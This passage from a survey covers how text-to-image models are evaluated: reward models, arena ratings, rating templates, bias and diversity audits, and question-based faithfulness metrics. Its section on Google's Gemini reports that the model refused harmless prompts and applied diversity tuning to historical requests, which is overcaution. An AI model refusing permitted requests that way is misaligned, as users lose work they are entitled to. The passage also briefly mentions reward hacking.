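*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared the best-known reward models of this kind. ImageReward was trained on choices by hired annotators, and PickScore on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of users' choices between images for their own prompts. The first Human Preference Score (HPS) model was trained on 25,000 user choices, and HPSv2 on choices by annotators. The table gives the share of human choices that each model predicted correctly on three test sets, where guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the correlation between each model's ranking of 11 generators and the human ranking.

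| Score | Comparisons in its own dataset | Pick-a-Pic | HPSv2's test set | HPSv3's test set | Correlation of model rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% | 0.30 |
| ImageReward | 137,000 | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% | 0.77 |
| PickScore | 584,000 | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% | 0.81 |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% | 0.87 |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% | 0.94 |

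Accuracy depends heavily on whose choices the model is predicting. PickScore is almost seven points more accurate than HPSv2 on Pick-a-Pic but less accurate on HPSv2's own test set. HPSv3 is the most accurate on those two test sets and a third, but the third is its own, and its training data includes HPSv2's training data. Much of its gain comes from using a VLM where most earlier models used CLIP. When Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP-based version on the same data, its accuracy on HPSv3's test set was 63.5%, no better than that of the older models.

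HPSv3 also changes the formula. It predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score, rather than a single number, and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the plausible scores. If the means in the example stay at 2 and 1 but each score has a standard deviation of 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A drops from 73% to about 68%. This lets the model make less confident predictions for pairs on which human labels are noisy.

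Developers also use reward models as training targets, which can lead to reward hacking.

### How arenas turn votes into ratings

A reward model's predictions can become outdated because they reflect the choices people made when its training data was collected. Arenas collect new choices continuously. A visitor types a prompt, sees two images from unnamed models and votes, and the site combines the votes into a ranking.

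Arenas usually report their results on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The expected share of votes for model A against model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. A difference of 1 between Bradley–Terry scores equals about 174 Elo points and gives the higher-rated model a 73% chance of winning. Models with equal Elo ratings split the votes evenly, while a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model 64% of the votes and a 400-point lead gives it 91%.

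In the traditional method, each vote changes both ratings in proportion to how surprising it was:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the rating change. With K = 32, a model rated 1,100 that beats one rated 1,000 gains only 11.5 points, because it had a 64% chance of winning. If it loses, it drops 20.5 points. The final ratings depend on the order of the votes, which makes little sense for generators that do not change between votes. An operator can avoid this by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes at once and converting them to the Elo scale.

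Rankings on this scale can make small differences look large. A leader 50 points ahead of the runner-up wins only about 57% of their head-to-head comparisons. With 1,000 votes between two evenly matched models, the 95% margin of error is about 22 points either way. It takes roughly 4,600 votes to show that a 10-point lead is real.

A rating also depends on what visitors ask for. If an arena's visitors mostly request portraits, a model that draws portraits well will lead even if it draws diagrams badly. Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, note that Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, collects real prompts by offering free use of the models. They expect people who post on social media to try more novel tasks than arena visitors do, because those people want to impress an audience. Other evaluations, such as GenOlympiad,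 nevertheless use arena ratings as a reference.

### How the question changes the ranking

Developers disagree about whether people should compare images or rate them one at a time. Google's report *Imagen 3* (2024) favours comparisons because raters are hard to calibrate on a scale of 1 to 5, where one person's 3 may be another's 4. Google gathered 366,569 ratings from 3,225 people of 71 nationalities, and used single-image judgements only for counting objects. Otani and colleagues chose single-image ratings, even though they expected them to be noisier. A comparison cannot show whether an image won because it was good or because its rival was bad, and the rival models soon go out of date.

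Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, tested both approaches on the same images. They generated pictures for 2,000 prompts with four models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, and versions of Muse and Imagen. Half the prompts came from existing collections. A language model helped to write the other half, which covers 12 skills divided into 36 sub-skills, such as writing gibberish or drawing "1 cat and 3 dogs". Raters judged only how well the images matched the prompts, using four annotation templates:

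- *Likert*: the rater scores the match from 1 to 5.
- *Word level*: the rater marks each word of the prompt as aligned or not aligned with the image.
- *Questions*: the rater answers a list of questions that software has generated from the prompt.
- *Side by side*: the rater picks the better match of two images.

All four allowed "unsure" as an answer. In the first version of Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), 40 raters gave about 108,000 answers in 2,675 hours, and word-level marking took about 30 seconds longer per image than a Likert rating.

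The more detailed templates were generally more reliable. On the existing prompts, Krippendorff's alpha for the four models ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 with word-level marking and from 0.36 to 0.78 with Likert ratings. Agreement between raters on side-by-side judgments was below 0.5 in six of 12 comparisons. This weakens the argument that side-by-side comparison is the dependable method, at least for judging faithfulness with only three raters.

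The template could also reverse a ranking. On the existing prompts, Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out as follows, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1:

| Template | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert | 0.60 | 0.67 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Word level | 0.74 | 0.86 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Questions | 0.84 | 0.76 | Imagen |
| Side by side | – | – | Imagen |

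These differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). On the skill-based prompts, Imagen came out ahead with all four templates.

Wiles and colleagues attribute some of the conflict to prompts that are hard to judge. A rater may not know what a bottle of Irn-Bru looks like, and people can reasonably disagree about "a futuristic sculpture". When the researchers kept only the prompts on which raters mostly agreed (531 existing and 725 skill-based), there were fewer conflicts, but the test was smaller and possibly easier. Other conflicts come from the templates. For "a bridge with no cars on it", word-level marking gave all four models full marks, but the question template gave them between 0.5 and 0.67 because one of its automatically written questions was whether there were cars.

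### Why a good ranking metric can misjudge single images

Wiles and colleagues also tested automatic metrics on three different jobs: scoring a single image, choosing the better of two images and ranking whole models. The results for the first two jobs, on the existing prompts, show that one does not guarantee the other:

| Metric | Correlation with Likert ratings of single images | Side-by-side choices predicted |
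|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.16 | 54.4% |
| PyramidCLIP | 0.27 | 64.3% |
| DSG | 0.47 | 49.6% |
| VQAScore | 0.54 | 73.1% |
| Gecko | 0.58 | 72.2% |

PyramidCLIP, a relative of CLIP, is much worse than the question-based DSG at scoring single images but much better at picking a winner. The team's own metric, Gecko, has a language model write a question for every keyword in the prompt, removes questions that the prompt does not support, and uses the probability that a VLM gives to the correct answer instead of a plain yes or no. VQAScore and Gecko used Google's Gemini Flash model here, while DSG used older models, which explains part of their lead over DSG. With the same older models as DSG, Gecko still scored 0.55 and 62.1%.

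Ranking whole models was easier. Only CLIP mistook a win for a loss, although some of the other metrics missed real differences or found ones that were not there. A metric can be poor on single images and still rank models correctly because its random errors average out over many images. Suppose one model's images are better than another's by 0.2 points on average, and a metric adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each image's score. For a single pair, the better model's image scores higher only about 56% of the time. Over 1,000 prompts, the errors in the average shrink to about 0.04, and the metric almost always ranks the two models correctly.

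The same pattern appears in the HPSv3 comparison, where PickScore predicted only 65.6% of individual choices but correlated at 0.81 with the human ranking of models. A developer could use such a score to compare two models but not to decide which pictures to discard. However, averaging does not remove a systematic bias, such as a preference for saturated colours.

### Whether people's choices are the right target

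On one view, people's choices are the target itself, so they are the most direct evidence of misalignment, and a checklist is only someone's theory of why people choose as they do. People also react to qualities that no benchmark designer thought to list. Ge and colleagues collected more than 31,000 prompts from social media posts about OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator. People rated the generator well above the best open model of its type, but an existing image-editing benchmark showed a much smaller gap. The relative gap on the editing prompts from social media was 3.2 times as large as on that benchmark.

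Critics reply that raters' choices favor attractive pictures. In the HPSv3 comparison, a score that predicts an image's beauty without using the prompt had a correlation of 0.76 with the human ranking of models, nearly as high as ImageReward's and far above CLIP's 0.30. This evidence is only suggestive, because better generators tend to improve in both beauty and faithfulness to the prompt, and CLIP measures faithfulness poorly.

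Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CulturalFrames*, found evidence against the critics on this point. They asked people in ten countries to rate images of family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in their own country. The benchmark has 983 prompts, 3,637 images from four models and 10,911 ratings. Overall scores correlated more strongly with how well the image matched the prompt (0.68) than with image quality (0.45). Nayak and colleagues contrast this with the Pick-a-Pic research, in which quality often dominated. Pick-a-Pic's side-by-side format may partly explain the difference, because when two images both roughly match a prompt, raters have little besides appearance to choose by.

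A stronger objection is that a single preference score hides disagreement. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer one style and 40% always prefer another. The Bradley–Terry model learns the same scores as it would if every rater chose the first style 60% of the time, and a generator that follows those scores always gives the minority the style they like less. Data collection can hide disagreement even earlier. HPSv3's annotators had to match the majority choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs to take part. Of the pairs these annotators labelled, Ma and colleagues trained only on those where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the cases on which tastes differ.

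Raters in CulturalFrames often disagreed, even when they came from the same country. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 for how well the image matched the prompt and 0.36 for the overall score. Raters from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil mostly complained about things named in the prompt, while those from Japan and Iran mostly complained about things that weren't, such as a missing ritual or the wrong clothes. A prompt for a Hindu wedding, for example, might not mention the priest and sacred fire that a viewer expects.

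These differences changed some rankings but not others. OpenAI's GPT-Image matched prompts best in every country. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generally beat Flux, another open model, but Flux did better in Germany, Poland and Iran. Each country's raters judged images for their own country's prompts, so the results cannot separate differences in taste from differences in how well a model draws each place.

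HPSv2 predicted overall scores relatively poorly in CulturalFrames, which Nayak and colleagues attribute to the limited range of people and prompts behind its preference data. But preference data can still help with content it does not cover. UnifiedReward, a VLM trained on varied human preferences and scores, had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of how well images matched their prompts, compared with 0.17 for the same VLM without that training. The correlation between human raters was itself only 0.38.

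Choices also give developers little help in finding errors. Developers cannot tell from a lost vote whether the problem was a sixth finger, a misspelled sign or an ugly colour. The comments that Ge and colleagues collected are more useful, since users named specific failures such as faces that changed identity, drifting colours and garbled text. For *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 80 annotators from art academies label images in detail, then trained a judge model to score 56 features. Even the best generators scored below 44 on anatomy and physical logic, although the leader, GPT Image 2, averaged about 65 overall. The judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.92 with those of human experts. However, the benchmark reflects the taste of trained artists rather than the public, and it comes from Alibaba, whose own model it ranks fifth.

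Rating images one at a time can give more detail about each but be less sensitive to small differences between them. *Draw and Tell* (2026) argues that a choice between two images hides the good and bad parts of each, so it also has a judge model rate every image alone from 0 to 5. Most of the difference found by side-by-side judging fell within a single step of that scale.

Votes also miss harm to the people depicted, who have no say, and skewed defaults, which a single pair of images cannot reveal.

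## Stereotypes, defaults and lost variety, from 2022

In April 2022, OpenAI warned that DALL-E 2 tended to draw builders as men, flight attendants as women and weddings in a Western style, as Gizmodo reported. Any one such picture is acceptable, so evaluators have to count across many images to find the skew. Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) analysed more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion images and found that they rarely showed women as doctors, lawyers or judges.

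### How an audit works

An auditor starts with neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", that don't specify the person's sex or ethnicity. The auditor generates many images per prompt with different seeds, labels the perceived sex or ethnicity of the person in each, and compares the shares with a reference distribution. With 100 images per prompt, the margin of error on a share near 50% is about 10 percentage points either way, so an audit this size can detect only large skews in a single occupation.

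Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, audited Stable Diffusion by generating 100 images for each of ten occupations, using the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the occupation. To label the images, they took photographs of people who had stated their own sex and race and averaged the CLIP embeddings for each group. They gave each generated image the label of the nearest average and compared the results with US labour statistics.

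The method labelled 99% of the generated software developers white, compared with 56% of software developers in the US. It labelled every housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant female. Besides exaggerating existing differences, the model reversed one between cooks and chefs, who earn nearly twice as much. In the US, a larger share of cooks than of chefs are white, but most of the generated chefs were white and most of the generated cooks were not.

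Text-to-image models also have defaults for objects. Bianchi and colleagues compared pictures of household objects from prompts that named no region with pictures from prompts that named North America, Asia or Africa. The North American set was the closest match for 99% of front doors and 96% of kitchens.

### An audit without identity labels

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) argues against labelling generated people by sex or ethnicity, because they do not exist and so have neither, and because appearance does not settle identity even in real people. The team instead generated 2,040 images from 68 prompts that combined four gender terms, including the unspecific "person", with 17 options for ethnicity. A vision-language model turned each image into an embedding, and an algorithm sorted the embeddings into 24 clusters. The team then matched pictures of 146 professions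 to these clusters. An auditor can therefore report that a picture of a technician resembles the pictures generated for "white man" without claiming that the technician is a white man.

One cluster contained 40.1% of all profession images. It was made up largely of images from prompts for white men or white people of unstated gender. The next table divides the professions into five groups by women's share of the US workforce. The last three columns give the share of images in clusters linked to the word "woman".

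| Professions | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second group | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle group | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth group | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the workforce's share of Black workers in the professions where that share was lowest and highest, but fell short in between. DALL-E 2 was far below it almost everywhere. In the professions with the most Black workers, who made up 22.1% of the workforce, clusters linked to "Black" held 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images and 4.5% of DALL-E 2's.

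The DALL-E 2 result is hard to reconcile with Bianchi and colleagues' observation that DALL-E's images of occupations showed a range of skin tones and both sexes, which they credited to OpenAI's safeguards. Bianchi and colleagues relied on examples rather than counts. Luccioni and colleagues used OpenAI's developer interface and could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts or whether they had reached the same model every day.

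### Who or what assigns the labels

Many later audits use DeepFace, a program that sorts faces into fixed categories. It is inexpensive to run and gives repeatable results, but it was trained mainly on real photographs, not generated images. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) used it on 8,000 images from four generations of Stable Diffusion. Each model was prompted with 20 occupations, using five phrasings per occupation and 20 seeds per phrasing. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people as men. One author checked 50 images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48, but with so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be as low as 87%.

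Gender classification errors matter most when they run mainly in one direction. If a program misclassifies 10% of women as men and makes no other mistakes, an even split will appear as 55% men. Such errors could not explain Gupta and Brown's main result, because DeepFace would have to misclassify more than half of women as men to turn an even split into 76.4% men. But they could easily explain a difference of a few percentage points between two models.

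Human labellers are another option, and *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) used crowd workers to record perceived attributes. Stereotypes act through what viewers see, so viewers' perceptions are arguably the right thing to measure, but collecting them costs more and they vary from person to person. Clustering images avoids fixed categories, but the results are harder to interpret. Some of the clusters that Luccioni and colleagues linked to "woman" also contain many images from "non-binary" prompts, so the share of images in those clusters only approximates the share of women.

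Differences in method may explain some contradictory results. Luccioni and colleagues used software to caption generated pictures of cleaners, and women appeared in the captions 20 percentage points more often than in the workforce. Gupta and Brown found that only 8–20% of the cleaners generated by models from the same family were women. Different prompts, model versions or labellers could each be responsible.

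Broad racial categories can also hide differences between models. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 with prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people from each model white. But colour measurements, corrected for lighting, showed darker skin on average in Gemini's images, at roughly 4.2 to 5.1 on a ten-step scale, compared with about 3.5 for GPT. However, Gemini's images mostly showed women, often with blush on their cheeks, which may have made their skin measure as darker.

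### What to compare the result with

Labour statistics can show whether a generator exaggerates an existing imbalance, but the evaluator must choose a country and a job category. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five generators with German rather than American employment data. In US data, "cleaner" could mean janitors, who are 29% female, or maids and housekeepers, who are 89% female. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%.

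An even split needs no statistics, and it suits a prompt such as "a person". Its defenders can also argue that a generator should not reproduce an unequal workforce, because repeated exposure to stereotyped images can reinforce prejudice, a concern that Bianchi and colleagues support with psychological research. The objection is that this standard counts an accurate picture of nursing as an error. Gupta and Brown's results show how much depends on the choice:

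| Model | Images showing men | Average distance from an even split, in points | Women's share compared with US workforce, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | −27.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | −27.6 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 | −31.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | −20.4 |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is no better than version 1.5 when measured against an even split, but almost seven points better when measured against the workforce. The two comparisons can give different results because a model that draws nearly all receptionists as women is far from an even split but close to a workforce that is 90% female.

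A third possible reference is the training data, which would show whether the model adds a skew of its own. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) explains that this is hard to estimate because the captions in the training data differ from the prompts people write. The study therefore measures only how the skew changes with the generation settings.

Some findings hold whichever reasonable reference the images are compared with. Between 1% and 18% of the scientists in Gupta and Brown's images were women, which is below an even split, the 48% in the US category they used, and the roughly 20% among physicists. For smaller skews, using only one reference partly determines what an audit finds.

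Outputs can also be judged against the user's context. Someone who asks for "football players" may welcome a range of people, while someone who asks for a medieval king of England probably wants a historically plausible one. No single target distribution suits both prompts. In 2024, Google found that Gemini, which it had tuned to show a range of people, also did so for historical prompts where a range was inaccurate.

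### How Google overcorrected

In February 2024, Google introduced a feature that let its Gemini app generate pictures of people, then withdrew it about three weeks later. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that Gemini had drawn racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white American Founding Fathers. Gizmodo (2024) also reported images of Black Vikings and apparent refusals to show white people.

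In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explains that two things went wrong. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world, but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan does not explain how the tuning worked, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fault lay in the image model, Imagen 2, or in the software around it.

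An audit that used only neutral prompts would have missed both faults, and could have given Gemini a good score for variety. A test that caught them would need three versions of each scene: one that leaves ethnicity open, one that specifies it, and one set in a time and place that largely determine it. The first should produce a range of ethnicities, and the other two should produce the ethnicity the prompt states or implies. Testers would also have to count refusals as results, since discarding them would hide the second fault. The test could be small. If half the pictures for a historical prompt were wrong, a sample of five would include at least one wrong picture about 97% of the time.

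### Measuring variety without a list of categories

An audit of sex or ethnicity cannot detect that every doctor has the same pose and the same blue background. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, measures variety without naming any attribute. An evaluator computes the similarity of every pair among n images, from 0 to 1, arranges the results in a table, and divides each entry by n. The eigenvalues of this table, written λ, add up to 1 and describe how the images spread over different directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

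Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ log λ )

The result is an effective number of distinct images, ranging from 1 for 100 identical images to 100 for 100 images with nothing in common. If the images form two equal groups, identical within each group and completely different between them, the score is 2. A 90–10 split gives about 1.4 whichever group is larger, so the score can show that a generator has collapsed towards one type of person but not which type.

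Variety is also easy to increase by making images worse or ignoring the prompt, so evaluators need to consider it together with realism and consistency, meaning the match with the prompt. *EvalGIM* (Hall, Mañas and colleagues, 2024) presents software that plots consistency against realism and diversity. It measures realism by precision and diversity by coverage, the share of real images that have at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. The best settings form a Pareto front, meaning that no other setting improves on them in one respect without being worse in another.

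Hall and colleagues tracked a generator through 650,000 training steps. Consistency rose until about step 450,000, then levelled off. Precision declined slightly, and coverage rose a little before falling. The decline in precision may reflect the reference photographs more than the generated images, which visibly improved.

In a comparison of four Stable Diffusion models, version 3 had the worst FID on all four image collections but the highest precision. Version 1.5 had a good FID, probably because its images were more varied. Averages can also hide regional losses. On photographs of everyday objects from around the world, version 3 recovered most of the variety that intermediate versions had lost, but its coverage for Africa was still lower than version 1.5's.

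### How faster generators change the defaults

Developers often replace a slow generator with a faster copy, for example by training a 30-step model to generate images in four steps. Individual images from the fast model can look just as good even though its defaults have changed. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this change for 14 pairs of slow and fast models. Each model made 64 images for each of 192 prompts, which combined 48 objects with four neutral phrasings, such as "a photo of a car". A small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, then labelled each object with one of 11 colours or "unclear".

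For each prompt, they computed the total variation distance between the two models' colours:

TV = ½ × Σ | share in slow model − share in fast model |

Suppose the slow model draws 40% grey cars, 30% red and 30% blue, and the fast one draws 20% grey, 50% red and 30% blue. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2, so a fifth of one model's cars would have to change colour for the two sets to match.

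Two samples from the same model differ by chance. To estimate this noise, Yin and colleagues repeatedly drew two random samples from the slow model's labels, measured the distance between them and averaged the results. They then subtracted this average from the raw distance. The table shows five of the pairs. FLUX.1-schnell is compared with the slow model FLUX.1-dev, and the others are compared with SDXL.

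| Fast model | Raw distance | Adjusted distance | Adjusted distance, human labels | Change in grey, points | Change in warm colours, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 0.402 | 0.254 | 0.208 | −6.9 | +8.2 |
| DMD2 | 0.384 | 0.235 | 0.193 | −12.4 | +15.9 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.346 | 0.203 | 0.168 | +1.9 | −7.0 |
| Lightning | 0.209 | 0.060 | 0.047 | −3.8 | +4.8 |
| LCM | 0.204 | 0.054 | 0.051 | −4.4 | +4.6 |

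Nearly three quarters of LCM's raw distance was noise. The largest adjusted distance among the 14 pairs was 0.303, for the four-step model NitroFusion. DMD2 and FLUX.1-schnell had similar distances but moved in opposite directions, so distance alone is not enough to describe the change. Backgrounds and lighting shifted less than colour, and camera angle hardly changed. When the prompt specified a colour, the shift fell by 74–90% in the five pairs tested, as expected if the shift mainly affects what the prompt leaves open.

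Subtracting the noise is enough for ranking models but not for proving that a given shift is real. In simulations with two identical distributions, the adjusted distance wrongly indicated a difference 56% of the time. Yin and colleagues therefore added a stricter check, which used half the images to see which colours had become more or less common and the other half to measure the change in those directions. Chance shifts in the first half tend not to recur in the second, so they cancel out on average. This check gave a false alarm in 5.2% of simulations.

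If Qwen made more mistakes on the fast models' images, its labels would show a shift where none existed. To check this, fifteen people labelled 300 images from SDXL, Turbo and LCM, with three people per image. Where the majority could name a colour, Qwen agreed with it 91% of the time, or 79% if the unclear images count as failures. Qwen's accuracy was 93.3% on SDXL's images, 89.5% on Turbo's and 90.7% on LCM's, and chance could explain these differences.

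A second study with 1,000 images and six pairs ranked the models in the same order as Qwen had, except that the two smallest shifts, LCM's and Lightning's, swapped places. The four large shifts are well established, but LCM's and Lightning's remain uncertain. With human labels, their margins of error included zero, and in a simulation, ten extra points of labelling error on the fast model created a false shift of 0.064, larger than either.

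Common scores for quality, preference and diversity each explained less than 5% of the variation in colour shift between objects. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its images over the colours, tracked the shift much better, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across six pairs. Much of the shift is therefore lost variety. But in 67 of 1,152 comparisons, entropy barely changed while the raw distance was at least 0.30, because one dominant colour had replaced another.

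This comparison uses the slow model as its baseline, so a fast model that kept all of the slow model's stereotypes would score perfectly. On 32 occupation prompts, Turbo increased the gender skew, while LCM and Lightning did not measurably change it. Yin and colleagues also tried to reduce the colour shift by generating 128 images per object and keeping the 32 whose colours best matched the slow model's. This reduced the human-measured shift by 10% for Turbo and 35% for FLUX.1-schnell, but raised the computation required from 15% to 65% of the slow model's. Training a generator on a reward model can also reduce variety.

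### Audits of current models

Balestri generated 400 images for each of four neutral prompts with each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5. Gemini drew women 93.7% of the time, and GPT drew men 70.6% of the time. Women made up 61.5% of the 3,200 images overall, a mild skew that hides the two models' strong, opposite ones. GPT's results also varied greatly with the wording of the prompt. It drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but only 27.5% of the time for "someone", so audits using only one or the other would have reached opposite conclusions.

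*BiasIG* (2026) found that seven of eight open models were fairly balanced by sex but not by race. SDXL was one of the seven, yet it drew 81% men in Gupta and Brown's test. The two studies used different prompts and scores, so neither result describes SDXL's behaviour in general.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is close to the test that Gemini needed in 2024. Each of its 1,831 scenes has a neutral prompt, one that requests the stereotype and one that requests its opposite. For the neutral prompts, the open model Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of images and the opposite in 5%. The team kept only scenes that had already tended to produce a stereotype in Qwen-Image, so these rates do not apply to prompts in general.

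A strong default can also make a model less likely to follow explicit prompts that contradict it. When all three images from a neutral prompt showed a stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of explicit requests for that stereotype and 54% of requests for the opposite. It drew a man every time the prompt was "a woman mover helping with relocation".

Newer commercial models had similar defaults. Of the four models tested, GPT Image 2 had the highest average stereotype score, 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5, although 99.6% of its images matched their neutral prompts. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 3.16, but that score covers only the images it returned. It returned no image for 21.2% of requests, mostly those about race, religion and professions.

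Dai and colleagues also tested whether a language model could reduce the stereotypes by rewriting the neutral prompts. They scored the images out of 100, with credit for matching the original prompt and more credit for weaker stereotypes. A general instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered Qwen-Image's score from 27.4 to 26.6. Telling the rewriter which stereotype to avoid raised the score to 36.0, although the combined score did not improve significantly with a second judge model.

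## Turning a prompt into checkable questions, from 2023

An image with the wrong number of animals may get a low CLIPScore, but the score doesn't identify the number as the problem. From 2023, researchers addressed this by splitting each prompt into small parts, called atoms, and checking each one separately. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, give the example "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep", which has five atoms: the pigs, their number, their colour, the sheep and the jumping. An image of two pink pigs jumping over a sheep gets four of the five right, missing only the number.

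### TIFA: a language model writes the questions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, automated the whole process:

1. A language model, GPT-3, lists the elements of the prompt and puts each into one of 12 categories, such as animal, colour or counting. It works from 15 examples that the researchers annotated by hand.
2. GPT-3 writes two questions for each element. For "three", these might be "Are there three pigs?" and "How many pigs are there?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4.
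3. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the software discards any question on which the two models disagree.
4. A VLM answers the remaining questions from the picture.

The score is the share of the N questions that the VLM answers as expected:

TIFA = (1/N) × Σ [VLM's answer to question i = expected answer]

The bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. If step 3 removes none of the ten questions about the pigs and the VLM makes no mistakes, the picture with two pigs fails both counting questions and scores 80%.

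To test the score, Hu and colleagues had people rate 800 images from five generators on a scale of 1 to 5. TIFA's rank correlation with these ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. They also released a benchmark of 4,081 prompts with 25,829 ready-made questions. On that benchmark, generators' scores fell rapidly once a prompt named more than five objects, animals or foods. Scores for real photographs with equally long captions did not fall this way, so the generators probably caused the drop rather than the VLM.

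The recommended VLM, mPLUG, still makes mistakes. It gave the same answer as people to 84.5% of questions. If its errors were independent, it would answer five questions in a row correctly only 43% of the time. Hu and colleagues found that mPLUG's errors caused less than a quarter of the answers that counted against an image. But they didn't check for the opposite mistake, in which a VLM gives the expected answer even though the image doesn't match the prompt.

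TIFA's multiple-choice questions make this mistake more likely. When a picture shows a sheep and no pigs, "How many pigs are there?" has no correct choice, and the image gets credit if the VLM picks the expected answer, three. Hu and colleagues added "None of the above" for their human annotators but not for the VLM.

### DSG: no colour for an absent pig

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found two more weaknesses in question-based scores. Many questions were duplicates, which gave some parts of a prompt extra weight. For 30 prompts, experts judged only 65.4% of TIFA's questions to be unique. VLMs also contradicted themselves, for example by answering that a picture had no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue.

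Their method, DSG, takes its name from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who analysed the meaning of sentences in terms of simpler propositions. A language model first lists the atoms, then turns each into one yes-or-no question, and finally records which questions depend on which. For the pigs, the result would look like this:

| Atom | Question | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | Are there pigs? | – |
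| Three | Are there three pigs? | Pigs |
| Pink | Are the pigs pink? | Pigs |
| Sheep | Is there a sheep? | – |
| Jumping over | Are the pigs jumping over the sheep? | Pigs, sheep |

A "no" to one question counts as a "no" to every question that depends on it:

DSG = (1/N) × Σ [VLM answers "yes" to question i and to every question it depends on]

A picture of a sheep alone therefore scores 20%, whatever the VLM would have answered about the colour of the missing pigs.

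Cho and colleagues collected new human ratings for TIFA's 160 test prompts. When Google's PaLI answered the questions, DSG's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the ratings, compared with 0.43 for TIFA's. With InstructBLIP as the VLM, TIFA's questions did slightly better than DSG's (0.46 against 0.44). The choice of raters mattered even more than the choice of VLM. TIFA with mPLUG had a correlation of 0.60 in the original study but only 0.35 with the new raters, although the prompts and generators were the same.

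The dependency rule raised the share of PaLI's answers that matched people's from 65.2% to 73.8%, but the correlation between the overall score and ratings stayed at 0.57. A picture without its main object probably scores poorly with or without the rule, so the order of the images hardly changes. The rule is therefore most useful to a developer who wants to know what went wrong.

DSG typically errs by giving too much credit for atoms that the VLM can't judge. PaLI was wrong on about 40% of counting questions, and it answered "yes" to nearly any question about written words if the picture contained some text. On prompts that tested counting, PaLI's answers gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 70.4%, while people's answers to the same questions gave it 48.0%. DSG therefore probably checks "three" least reliably of the five atoms in the pig prompt.

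### GenEval: an object detector and some geometry

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, did without a language model. They generated 553 prompts from six templates, so the atoms of each prompt were known in advance. The objects come from the 80 categories in COCO, which include sheep but not pigs, and no template describes an action. GenEval therefore can't test the pig prompt, but it can test simpler prompts with a cow in place of the pigs:

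| Task | Number of prompts | A prompt of this form |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a sheep |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a cow and a sheep |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of three cows |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a pink cow |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a cow above a sheep |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a pink cow and a white sheep |

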